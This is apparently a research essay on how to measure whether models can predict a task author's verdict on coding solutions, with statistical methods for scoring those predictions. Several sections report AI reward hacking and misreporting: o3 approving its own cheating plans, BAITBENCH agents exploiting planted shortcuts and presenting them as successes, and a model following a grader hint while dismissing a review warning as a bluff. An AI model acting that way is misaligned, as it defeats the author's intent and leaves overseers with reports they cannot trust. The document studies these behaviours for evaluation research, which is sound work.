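In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. When a model rated its own patch in a new conversation that presented the patch as a user's, its ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when the request for a rating came in the message after the patch, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Models mostly became more generous towards incorrect patches, and their ratings of correct ones changed less.

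Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, and it was weaker or absent when a different model or a person had written the code in the model's earlier message. A researcher who tests a model only on stored patches written by others may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work.

The AUROC of 0.99 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found, although in both cases the model judged a finished patch that it had not written in the same conversation. The tasks may explain much of the gap. Khullar and colleagues gave the models the relevant files and asked for a patch in one step. In SWE-bench Pro, the changes average 107 lines across about four files, so errors are probably harder to spot. Kaddour and colleagues also found that models did not consistently prefer their own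 code. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

Most studies of predicted verdicts should present each solution in a new conversation without naming its author. A study of whether a model can be trusted to review its own work has to ask for the prediction in the conversation where the model did the work.

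### How many times to ask

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different answers. If a model has a 50% chance of answering yes, the share of yes answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with 10 samples and about 5 points with 100.

Measuring how sure a model is that the author will accept a solution requires asking it for a probability. Repeating a yes/no question and counting the yeses measures only how consistent its answers are. A model that considers acceptance 80% likely may say yes every time, because yes is the better guess.

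Repeated samples also don't replace more cases. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the cases and 50% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and the standard error of a study depends on how the researcher spends her samples:

- 100 cases asked once each give a standard error of 4.6 points;
- 100 cases asked ten times each give 2.4 points;
- 1,000 cases asked once each give 1.4 points.

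With 100 cases, no number of repetitions can bring the error below 2 points. Author verdicts cost far more than model answers, so a researcher will usually collect as many verdicts as she can afford and then ask the model about each one several times. Some repetitions should use different wordings. Repetition doesn't help if the model is consistently wrong, and Blandfort and Pawar found that their models' poor predictions were stable when repeated.

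### What o3 said about its own plans

After o3 produced the first cheating plan described in METR's June 2025 post on reward hacking, METR asked it, "Does the above plan or action adhere to the user's intention in this task?" o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions matched the user's intentions, although METR regarded them as reward hacking. METR gives no counts for those tasks.

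METR asked o3 a yes/no question about its own plan, in the same conversation, and sampled the answer ten times. All ten answers were "no", so o3 was consistent on this plan (the 95% confidence interval for its rate of "no" is about 69% to 100%), but a single plan can't show how often it would judge plans correctly. METR reports no answers to the same question about honest plans, and a model might say "no" to those too if it takes the question as a hint that something is wrong.

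Still, the "no" answers are better evidence than the "yes" answers. Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to be lenient towards what they have just done. o3 went against that tendency the ten times it rejected its own plan, but we would expect a lenient model to approve the other plans.

There are three ways to read those approvals.

One possibility is that o3 misread the author and sincerely believed the user would be happy with the result. METR similarly suggests that models may treat its tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

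Another possibility is that the task was ambiguous, so a careful person might also have approved the plan. METR left one task out of its count for a related reason. The task allowed only a small set of operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and models often used forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether they had forgotten the rule or were breaking it to score better.

The last possibility is that o3 predicted that the user would object but defended the plan anyway, because training had rewarded answers that present its work favourably.

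METR's questions can't separate these readings, but further questions could. Suppose a model submits Solution C for the median task and says that this is what the user wanted. A researcher can show the solution to a new copy of the model and present it as somebody else's work. If the copy predicts that the author will reject it, the model can recognise the problem, and its first answer was insincere or biased by having written the code. If the copy predicts that the author will accept it, the researcher needs the author's verdict and the opinions of several engineers. If the engineers agree with the author and the model doesn't, the model has misjudged what the author wanted. If the engineers are divided, the task is ambiguous.

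### What agents write without being asked

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, studied what agents wrote about their own reward hacks. They gave seven agents three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on data the agent never sees. In one kind, the training and test rows come from the same sources, which are named in the data. An agent can average the known answers for each source and use those averages to predict the test rows, but the hidden data contain only new sources.

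Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each of 1,258 submissions was a reward hack, and they agreed that 681 were. A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified what the agents had written in those runs.

| What the agent's text contained | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
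| Mentioned only general concerns, such as overfitting | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| No usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

In 404 runs (59.3%, the first two rows combined), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method. Most of these agents described the shortcut approvingly, so their descriptions are weak evidence that they expected anyone to object. The mix also varied by agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its hacks and questioned it in 1.1%, compared with 43.2% and 34.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

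A model assigned all of these labels, and Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the seven agents. Prasad and colleagues found contradictions within 28 of its 675 outputs. They had people check some of the judgements about whether a run was a hack, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 mostly difficult cases. They report no human check of the labels in the table.

Nobody asked these agents what the task author would accept, and the answer isn't obvious. Half of the runs used a prompt that told the agent to get the best score and did not mention generalisation. That prompt forbade using the test answers directly but did not forbid averaging by source. Its sample experiment log included an attempt to average by group, marked as discarded. A programmer could reasonably see averaging by source as good use of the data. An agent that presented it as a success may have been right about what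 an author who wanted only the score would accept.

The other half of the runs used a prompt that explicitly ruled out such shortcuts, making the author's wishes much clearer. It reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, but it changed how agents described their shortcuts. Among 238 matched pairs in which the agent hacked under both prompts, the share presenting the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share calling it invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Prasad and colleagues also asked some agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure as they worked. Agents that did so cheated in 56.3% of runs, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

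### Why actions are a poor substitute

We can't reliably avoid these difficulties by inferring the model's prediction from what it submits. It might submit the upper median because it predicts that the author wants that median, because training rewarded similar answers, or because it had to submit something even though it was unsure.

The effect of rewards is clearest when the author's wishes are explicit. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the prompt contains an instruction and a hint that the grader rewards an odd number instead. The model followed the hint more and more often during reinforcement learning. It still followed the hint, though less often, when told that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. It ignored the hint when the prompt labelled the quantity a cost or a loss, so it was not just copying whatever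 number appeared.

The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the model did late in this training, so the behaviour is not fixed. The model's reasoning was also hard to interpret, because it went back and forth over what the developers meant and sometimes concluded that a warning about human review was a bluff. An odd number could therefore mean that the model had ignored the instruction, or that it had convinced itself the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint. Telling these apart would at least require a separate question about what the developers wanted.

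An agent can also consider a choice that meets a requirement, then commit to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. Wang and Zhang (2026) call this specification satisficing in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. In their main example, the agent had to write a function that repairs the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields". It first planned to change only the failed fields, then switched to a design that could overwrite the others, writing that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

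"Likely acceptable" is a predicted verdict, and the tests suggest that it was wrong. However, the submission alone would not have shown that the agent had considered the correct reading first. Wang and Zhang sort the reasons that agents give into four types, which are easy to imagine for a median task whose specification asks for the average of the two middle values:

- the requirement can be read another way ("'average' could mean a typical value, so the upper one will do");
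- the awkward situation will not arise ("nobody will pass a list of even length");
- a weaker version is good enough ("the upper value is close to the average");
- the requirement conflicts with another one ("the function should return a whole number, so it can't return 2.5").

How agents were asked to report such choices affected their pass rate. Wang and Zhang interrupted each agent just before it wrote code, with a message that claimed to come from the task's maintainers. It asked where the agent thought a requirement could be handled differently, so that the maintainers could revise the description. The agent then had to reconsider each reported choice. With GPT-5.6 Luna on 113 DeepSWE tasks, this raised the pass rate from 43.4% to 49.6%. Asking for the same report without putting the agent in this advisory role left the rate at 43.4%, and asking the agent to check its plan for mistakes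 gave 44.2%.

The difference is seven tasks in a single run, and a pass rate doesn't measure whether the reports were accurate. The method also relies on a false statement, which the next message retracts with an apology. Even so, the result fits Blandfort and Pawar's, where models were more forthcoming when they could answer without incriminating themselves.

An agent's own tests show what it thinks the correct behaviour is, but passing them was a weak predictor of passing hidden tests in *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper used 73 programming tasks in which ten agents built a feature in stages, with each stage extending the agent's earlier code. Agents finished 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the agent's last test had failed, 45.2% of stages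 still passed the hidden tests. Among stages that followed a failed stage, 24.5% of those that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden tests, compared with 22.6% overall.

One problem is that an agent's tests contain the same misreadings as its code. The FeatureArc team examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every listed requirement and its code passed those tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34 stages, the specification stated the expectation that the code failed to meet. The expectation followed from the specifications in another 12 and from the existing code in the remaining 14, so none of the failures came from a requirement that only the author could know.

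A model can also behave correctly without being able to explain its behavior. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning (further training on examples) taught a model to avoid certain ingredients in recipes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while the model's score for stating the rule when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A researcher who judged this model by its actions would overestimate its understanding.

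### Training models to confess

Developers can train models to give honest answers about their work. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to follow their main answer with a confession, a separate report on whether the model did what it was supposed to do. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, so a model that cheated on the task lost no reward by admitting it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the result as a low false negative rate, meaning the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

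That is encouraging, but accuracy also depends on the rate of false confessions, since a model that confessed after every answer would have no false negatives. The rate of false confessions can be substantial in models without this training. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations or promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. There were only 40 questions per trait, but the difference between the models is large.

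Confessions also depend on how the question is asked. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes using three different questions to ask models about quirks that researchers had implanted in 14 cases, and the confession rate varied greatly with the question. A control model that had learned from a harmless model gave a specific, alarming confession that matched none of the implanted quirks, and the question largely determined its details.

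A confession that a developer requests in the prompt, without special training, may add little to the model's answer. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a self-report of this kind, written in the same response as the answer, and found that it mostly repeated the answer, though this was a single case study. Writing the two together may make it harder for the model to take a fresh view of its work, as it did when Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate a patch in the response that contained it.

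Confessions also differ from predicted verdicts because an accurate confession may not show whether the author would accept the solution. A model that submits Solution C can report that the program returns 3 only for the tested list, and hardly any author would accept that. But submitting Solution A or B isn't dishonest, and the model can accurately report that it chose the average or the upper value whether or not the author agrees with the choice.

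## Scoring the predictions

Suppose one author wrote 40 programming tasks, and a researcher showed her five solutions to each. She accepted 120 of the 200 solutions and rejected 80. A model then predicted whether she had accepted each solution, without seeing her verdicts.

| | Model predicts accept | Model predicts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author accepts | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Author rejects | 32 | 48 | 80 |
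| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The model matched the author on 110 + 48 = 158 solutions, an accuracy of 79%. A program that always predicts acceptance would match her on 120, or 60%, so the model improves on it by 19 percentage points. Because accuracy counts all mistakes alike, it doesn't show that the model wrongly rejected only 10 solutions but wrongly accepted 32.

The true-accept rate is the share of acceptable solutions that the model predicts she will accept, 110/120 = 91.7%. The false-accept rate is the share of unacceptable solutions that it predicts she will accept, 32/80 = 40%. Neither means much alone, because a program that always predicts acceptance has a perfect true-accept rate and one that always predicts rejection has a perfect false-accept rate. Youden's index, which comes from medical testing, combines them:

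J = true-accept rate − false-accept rate = 0.917 − 0.400 = 0.517

Youden's J is 0 for any predictor that ignores the solution and 1 for a perfect one. Balanced accuracy is the same measure rescaled to (J + 1)/2, which is 75.8% here.

Youden's index does not show which kind of mistake a model makes. A more cautious model that accepted 74 of the 120 good solutions and 8 of the 80 bad ones would have the same index.

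| | Example model | Cautious model | Always accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 73% | 60% |
| True-accept rate | 91.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| False-accept rate | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Youden's index | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0 |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The last row gives the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning. It is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by that doubled number plus the number of mistakes of both kinds, here 220/(220 + 32 + 10). The formula leaves out correct rejections, so the cautious model, which rejects 72 of the 80 bad solutions, scores below a program that rejects none of them.

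Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a case at Meta where the choice of judge model depended on the statistic used. On 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the rest, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% to 85%) and a higher F1 score, but the first had a higher Youden's index (0.61 to 0.49).

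They prefer Youden's index, J, because it determines how much of a true difference between agents appears in the model's predictions. If the author accepts 60% of one agent's solutions and 50% of another's, the example model will predict acceptance for 71% and 65.8%. The ten-point difference shrinks to 5.2 points, which is the original difference multiplied by J. This assumes that the model has the same error rates on both agents' work. The argument also concerns ranking agents, where a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection do equal damage. A researcher who cares more about one kind of error needs the two error rates separately.

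### Kappa and rare rejections

Cohen's kappa asks how far agreement exceeds what two unrelated judges would reach by chance. The author accepts 60% of the solutions and the model 71%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.60 × 0.71 = 42.6% of the solutions and both would reject 0.40 × 0.29 = 11.6%, so they would agree on 54.2%. Kappa is the excess over that figure as a share of the largest possible excess:

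κ = (0.79 − 0.542)/(1 − 0.542) = 0.54

Like accuracy, kappa doesn't show whether the model wrongly accepts solutions or wrongly rejects them. It also falls when one verdict is rare, even if the model judges each kind of solution as accurately as before. In the next table, the true-accept rate stays at 91.7% and the false-accept rate at 40%, and only the share of solutions that the author rejects changes.

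| Solutions the author rejects | Accuracy | Always accept | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 79.0% | 60% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 88.5% | 90% | 0.45 |
| 4% | 90.4% | 96% | 0.29 |

Accuracy rises down the table while kappa falls, and in the last two rows the model is less accurate than a baseline that always predicts acceptance. Two studies that report kappas of 0.54 and 0.29 may therefore have tested equally skilled models on different mixes of solutions.

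Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show the same effect with real verdicts in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog should breed, and they agreed on 53 (88%). Kappa was only 0.18, because the vets said yes to nearly every dog. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between yes and no, kappa rose to 0.77.

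They suggest reporting agreement on each verdict separately. Positive agreement is the same as the F1 score. Negative agreement is the equivalent for rejections, and in the example it is 96/(96 + 32 + 10) = 0.70, against 0.84 for acceptances. For the dogs, positive agreement was 94% and negative agreement was 22%, so the vets mostly disagreed about which dogs to exclude. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which used judge models to rate AI agents, likewise reports plain agreement beside a chance-corrected coefficient, because one rating dominates for several of the qualities rated.

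Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when one side of the comparison is the truth, so they would not use kappa here. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* similarly distinguishes validity, which is agreement with a gold standard, from reliability, which is agreement between two raters of equal standing. An author's verdict on her own task is the gold standard by definition, so true-accept and false-accept rates suit predicted verdicts better than kappa does. Kappa is more useful for comparing two engineers on a panel, or an author's first and second reviews. Many published studies report only kappa, however, so comparing results with theirs requires reporting it as well.

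### Why false accepts matter most

Only the 80 rejected solutions test whether a model can recognise a solution that the author would refuse. A model can easily score 91.7% on accepted solutions by tending to predict acceptance. The same tendency produces the 40% on rejected solutions, where the model accepts solutions like C, which returns the right answer only for the tested list.

The share of predicted acceptances that are wrong depends on how many of the solutions are bad. Of the 142 solutions that the example model would pass, the author would reject 32, or 23%. If she found only 60 of the 200 acceptable, the same model would pass 55 good solutions and 56 bad ones, so about half of its predicted acceptances would be wrong.

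Wrong rejections matter more when a flawed test rejects acceptable work, as it did with Solution A, because the model is then useful only if it predicts acceptance despite the test result. A model that keeps its false-accept rate low by rejecting everything unusual would fail on these cases. This is one reason to score different kinds of case separately. Suppose the 200 solutions divide as follows.

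| Kind of case | Good solutions accepted | Bad solutions accepted | Accuracy | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58 of 60 | 2 of 20 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Edge case | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Underspecified | 22 of 25 | 8 of 15 | 72.5% | 0.35 |
| Flawed test | 11 of 15 | 13 of 25 | 57.5% | 0.21 |
| All | 110 of 120 | 32 of 80 | 79% | 0.52 |

The model's overall accuracy of 79% doesn't represent its accuracy on any of the four groups. It is nearly perfect on ordinary cases, which mostly require it to read code. On flawed tests, it does worse than always predicting rejection, which would be right 62.5% of the time. A researcher could raise the overall accuracy to 90% by adding ordinary cases, or lower it to 60% by planting more flaws, without changing the model.

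Small groups give imprecise results. The false-accept rate was 13 out of 25 on flawed tests (95% confidence interval about 34% to 70%) and 2 out of 20 on ordinary cases (3% to 30%). These figures support the claim that the model accepts bad solutions more readily when the test is flawed, but they don't support any ranking of the other groups. Underspecified cases also need to be split into those where the missing detail is a requirement a reader could infer and those where it is a preference only the author knows.

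### Scoring probabilities

When the model states a probability p instead of a yes or no, the Brier score measures the squared distance between p and what happened:

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the author accepts and 0 if she rejects. Lower is better. In the median task, the calculated probabilities for Solutions A, B and C were 0.5, 0.8 and about 0. If the author turns out to want the upper median, she accepts only B, and the score is (0.25 + 0.04 + 0)/3 = 0.10. If she wanted the ordinary median, she accepts only A, and it is (0.25 + 0.64 + 0)/3 = 0.30. A model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging, since the best number to state is always the one it believes.

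A calibration table shows whether the stated probabilities match how often the author accepts solutions. Suppose the example model used only four probabilities, and the researcher counts how many solutions the author accepted at each one.

| Stated probability | Solutions | Author accepted | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| 70% | 42 | 28 | 67% |
| 30% | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| 10% | 30 | 2 | 7% |

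The model is close to calibrated except at the top, where its 95% predictions are right 82% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.167. Always predicting 60% would give 0.24, and treating the model's yes-or-no answers as probabilities of 1 and 0 would give 0.21, which is their error rate. Nearly half of the 0.167 comes from 18 bad solutions that the model rated 95% likely to be good, because each has a squared error of 0.90.

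A program that says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated on this collection but can't tell any two solutions apart. Replacing the model's four numbers with the observed rates would lower its Brier score only from 0.167 to 0.158, so most of the remaining error comes from the model's difficulty in separating good solutions from bad. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays at 0.80 after the replacement. The researcher should work out the replacement values on one set of tasks and test them on another, or the improvement will be partly an artefact.

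Probabilities make it possible to trade false accepts for false rejects. Counting only a stated probability of 95% as a predicted acceptance lowers the false-accept rate from 40% to 22.5%, but it also lowers the true-accept rate from 91.7% to 68.3%.

### Comparing the score with the noise ceiling

A score of 79% is good if the noise ceiling, the highest achievable score, is 80%, but poor if it is 100%. Suppose the task author reviews 50 of the solutions again some weeks later and reverses 5 of her verdicts. With this 10% disagreement rate, the formulas for repeat reviews give a noise ceiling between 90% and about 95%.

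Dividing 79 by 90 gives 88%, which sounds impressive, but always predicting acceptance would score 67% by the same method. METR could divide by its 68% baseline because an acceptance rate has a natural floor of zero. Accuracy needs the baseline subtracted first:

(79 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 63%

With the higher ceiling of 95%, the result is 55%, so the model is a little more than halfway from a trivial guess to the best possible predictor.

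That conclusion rests on only 50 repeat reviews. Five reversals in 50 are compatible with a true reversal rate anywhere from 4% to 21%. At 21%, the lower estimate of the ceiling would be 79%, the same as the model's score. A researcher who wants to claim that a model falls short of the ceiling has to spend a good part of her budget on repeat reviews.

The Brier score has a single limit instead of a range. If the author accepts a particular solution with probability p, the best prediction is p, which has an expected score of p(1 − p). Two reviews of that solution disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The lowest possible expected Brier score, half the disagreement rate, is therefore 0.05 here. The example model's score is 38% of the way from 0.24 to 0.05.

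When nobody can ask the author twice, agreement between other people can serve as a rough substitute for the author's own consistency. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) notes that two experts who labelled the same 84 web-agent runs as successes or failures agreed on 89.3% of them (kappa 0.78). This would put the highest achievable accuracy for predicting one such expert's labels between 89% and 94%.

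### How many tasks

The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.79 × 0.21/200), or 2.9 points, for an interval of about 79% ± 5.6. The formula assumes that the 200 predictions are independent, but the five solutions to each task share a specification, a test and whatever the model misunderstood about them. If the model wrongly thinks that the author wants the upper median, it will probably misjudge several solutions at once.

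When each task has m solutions and the correctness of predictions within a task has correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the factor is 2.6 and the interval widens to ± 9.1 points. The 200 solutions then give about as much precision as 77 independent ones. If the correlation were perfect, they would give only as much as 40, one for each task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for standard errors that account for this grouping, and reports an even larger effect in a real example, where the adjustment increased the standard errors by a factor of up to three.

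The researcher can compute a confidence interval for every statistic in this example by resampling tasks. She draws 40 tasks at random from her 40, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She then recomputes the statistic using all five solutions to each drawn task. She repeats the whole process, including the draw, 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, automates this, and Li resamples tasks in the same way. When comparing models, the researcher should use the same draws for each one, since models tend to do poorly on the same tasks.

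Resampling does not give reliable intervals when a study is very small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated tests with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that explicitly modeled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

The false-accept rate needs the most tasks, because only rejected solutions count toward it. The example has 80 rejected solutions, two per task on average. With the same correlation, the interval around a rate of 40% is about ± 13 points. Narrowing it to ± 10 points would take about 65 tasks, and ± 5 points about 260. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-accept rates of 40% and 30%, each model would need to judge about 350 rejected solutions, if each solution came from a different task and the two models judged separate sets. Fewer are usually needed if both models judge the same solutions.

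A fixed number of author verdicts gives a more precise estimate of accuracy when it covers more tasks. Two solutions to each of 100 tasks would give an interval of ± 6.7 points, compared with ± 9.1 for five solutions to each of 40. However, the author then has to write, or at least remember, 100 tasks. She can also choose solutions that are likely to be bad, since the false-accept rate doesn't depend on how many bad solutions there are. But choosing them by the model's predictions would change the rate she wants to measure.

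### Correcting a predicted acceptance rate

When there is no time to ask task authors, researchers often want a model's predictions just to estimate what share of an agent's solutions the authors would accept. The raw estimate is biased. The example model predicts that the author would accept 71% of the solutions, but the author accepted 60%.

If the two error rates are known, the bias can be undone. A predicted acceptance comes either from a good solution or from a bad one that got through:

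predicted rate = true-accept rate × true rate + false-accept rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was meant for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

estimated true rate = (predicted rate − false-accept rate)/Youden's index

Here (0.71 − 0.40)/0.517 gives 0.60, as expected, because the rates came from the same 200 solutions. If the researcher then runs the model on 5,000 new solutions and it predicts acceptance for 58%, the correction gives (0.58 − 0.40)/0.517 = 0.35. The correction estimates only the overall acceptance rate and doesn't identify which predicted acceptances are wrong.

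The uncertainty is much larger than 5,000 solutions would suggest. The standard interval for the 58% is only ± 1.4 points, but the 40% came from 80 solutions, and dividing by 0.517 almost doubles any error in it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. Here that interval runs from 19% to 48%, and it still does not account for the grouping of solutions by task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both sources of uncertainty with a bootstrap. Each round resamples whole papers and redraws the judge's two error rates, which came from 70 and 94 labelled pairs.

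Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-accept rate, so the best split of 200 author verdicts would have been about 150 rejected solutions and 50 accepted ones, which would have narrowed the interval by about a fifth. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot round to find a good split. They also report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 in one setting, but the corrected rate there is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off, so most studies will probably need more labels.

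The correction is useless when Youden's index is small, because the formula divides by it (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Too few labels have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also can't recover defects when the judge flags none, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026) with a batch where people had confirmed 23.

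It may also be better not to use the model. If the researcher had instead asked the author about 200 of the new solutions, chosen at random, the interval would have been about ± 7 points, half as wide as the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than asking directly, assuming that model predictions cost nothing. If a judge recognises good and bad solutions equally well, its Youden's index must be at least 0.71 even in the most favourable case, where half of the solutions are acceptable. None of the seven judges they placed on this scale for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, was good enough, though a judge did qualify on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore useful mainly when one set of verdicts can be reused for several later batches.

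### Using a few author verdicts to correct many predictions

Evaluators can also combine a small random sample of author verdicts with the model's predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) takes the model's average prediction over the whole collection and subtracts the model's average error on the sample. The method needs no assumption about how accurate the model is.

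Suppose the researcher asks the author to judge 200 of the 5,000 new solutions. She accepts 74 of them (37%). The model predicts she will accept 120 (60%), and she accepts 68 of those. On this sample, the model overestimates the acceptance rate by 23 percentage points. It predicted a 58% acceptance rate over all 5,000 solutions, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 23 = 35%.

The estimate improves on the author's own 37% because it also uses the other 4,800 solutions. The model predicted acceptance for 60% of the sample and 58% of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. Lowering the estimate allows for this difference.

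How far to move it depends on how well the model tracks the author. The plain method moves the estimate by the full two points, which is too much for a model that is often wrong. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version that multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimate = author's rate in the sample + λ × (predicted rate overall − predicted rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 0 removes the model's influence, and λ = 1 gives the plain method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even when the model is biased. The best λ in the example is about 0.47.

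| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 predictions, uncorrected | 58% | 57% to 59% |
| 200 author verdicts alone | 37% | 30% to 44% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 35% | 28% to 42% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 36% | 30% to 42% |

The uncorrected predictions give the narrowest interval, but it is far from the other three. The plain method does slightly worse than the author's verdicts alone (± 6.9 points against ± 6.7), because the model's mistakes add more noise than its predictions remove. The tuned version gives ± 5.8, about what 260 author verdicts alone would give, so a model with 79% accuracy modestly reduces the number of verdicts needed. *PPI++* reports that tuning is essentially never worse than the plain method or the verdicts alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of verdicts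 a study needs, and these reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions carry no information.

Li found similar results with real coding agents, using test results in place of author verdicts. He estimated the difference in success rate between two versions of an agent from 80 labelled tasks. The average interval was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone, 19.8 with the plain method, and 14.2 with the tuned method. The tuned 95% intervals contained the true difference 89.5% of the time with only 20 tasks and 94.4% with 160, so they are too narrow when the sample is very small.

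Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the whole collection. If the researcher had reused her original 200 solutions, where the model overestimated the acceptance rate by only 11 points, she would have estimated 58 − 11 = 47% for the new ones, which is much too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 35% from the same labels because it allows the share of acceptable solutions to change. But it assumes that the model's two error rates stay the same, and they may not if the new solutions come from a different agent. A random sample of author verdicts from each new collection avoids both problems.

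## How well models match reference verdicts on real submissions

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, in which many task authors would judge solutions to their own programming tasks and a current model would predict their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues asked original authors to grade AI-written research, but the study included only two papers, and the authors rejected both. Other studies compare models with blind reviewers, maintainers' past decisions, hired annotators or test results. The false-accept rates in these studies range from zero to almost 90%, so it matters a great deal which reference the researchers used and what they showed the model.

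### Grades from the people who wrote the tasks

The closest match to the ideal design is a study of German law exams. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had legal experts write 15 new exam cases with reference solutions. For each case, they selected one solution written by a person working unaided, one by a person using AI and one by a language model. The expert who wrote the case graded all three, and three other reviewers graded each solution blind. This produced 180 reviews of 45 solutions.

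A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, then graded the same solutions using the case, the reference solution and the same rubric. Its grades correlated at 0.76 with the human grades, and Cohen's kappa was 0.60. That agreement is respectable for a subject in which people disagree a lot. In an earlier study that Nagl and colleagues cite, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

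Nagl and colleagues also ran a replacement test, which checks, for each human reviewer, whether the judge agrees with the other reviewers about as well as that person does. The score is the share of reviewers for whom this holds, and the pass mark is 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0.00 on solutions written by language models. There were only 15 model-written solutions, but judge models mostly have to assess submissions of that kind.

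This test uses the blind reviewers' grades as the reference. Nagl and colleagues excluded the case writers' grades from the pool because the writers know which solution they intended. That makes sense for measuring how reliably lawyers grade, but a study of predicted verdicts would use the writer's grade as the reference.

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses authors' criteria rather than their verdicts. It divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately gradable items, using rubrics that the papers' authors helped to write. To test judge models, the researchers compared the models' grades on these items with those of human graders. A judge based on o3-mini, now an old model, reached an F1 score of 0.83. Because the human graders were applying the rubrics, the score measures how well the judge could check a requirement that somebody had already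 written down, not whether it could have worked out the requirement from the task.

### What maintainers merged

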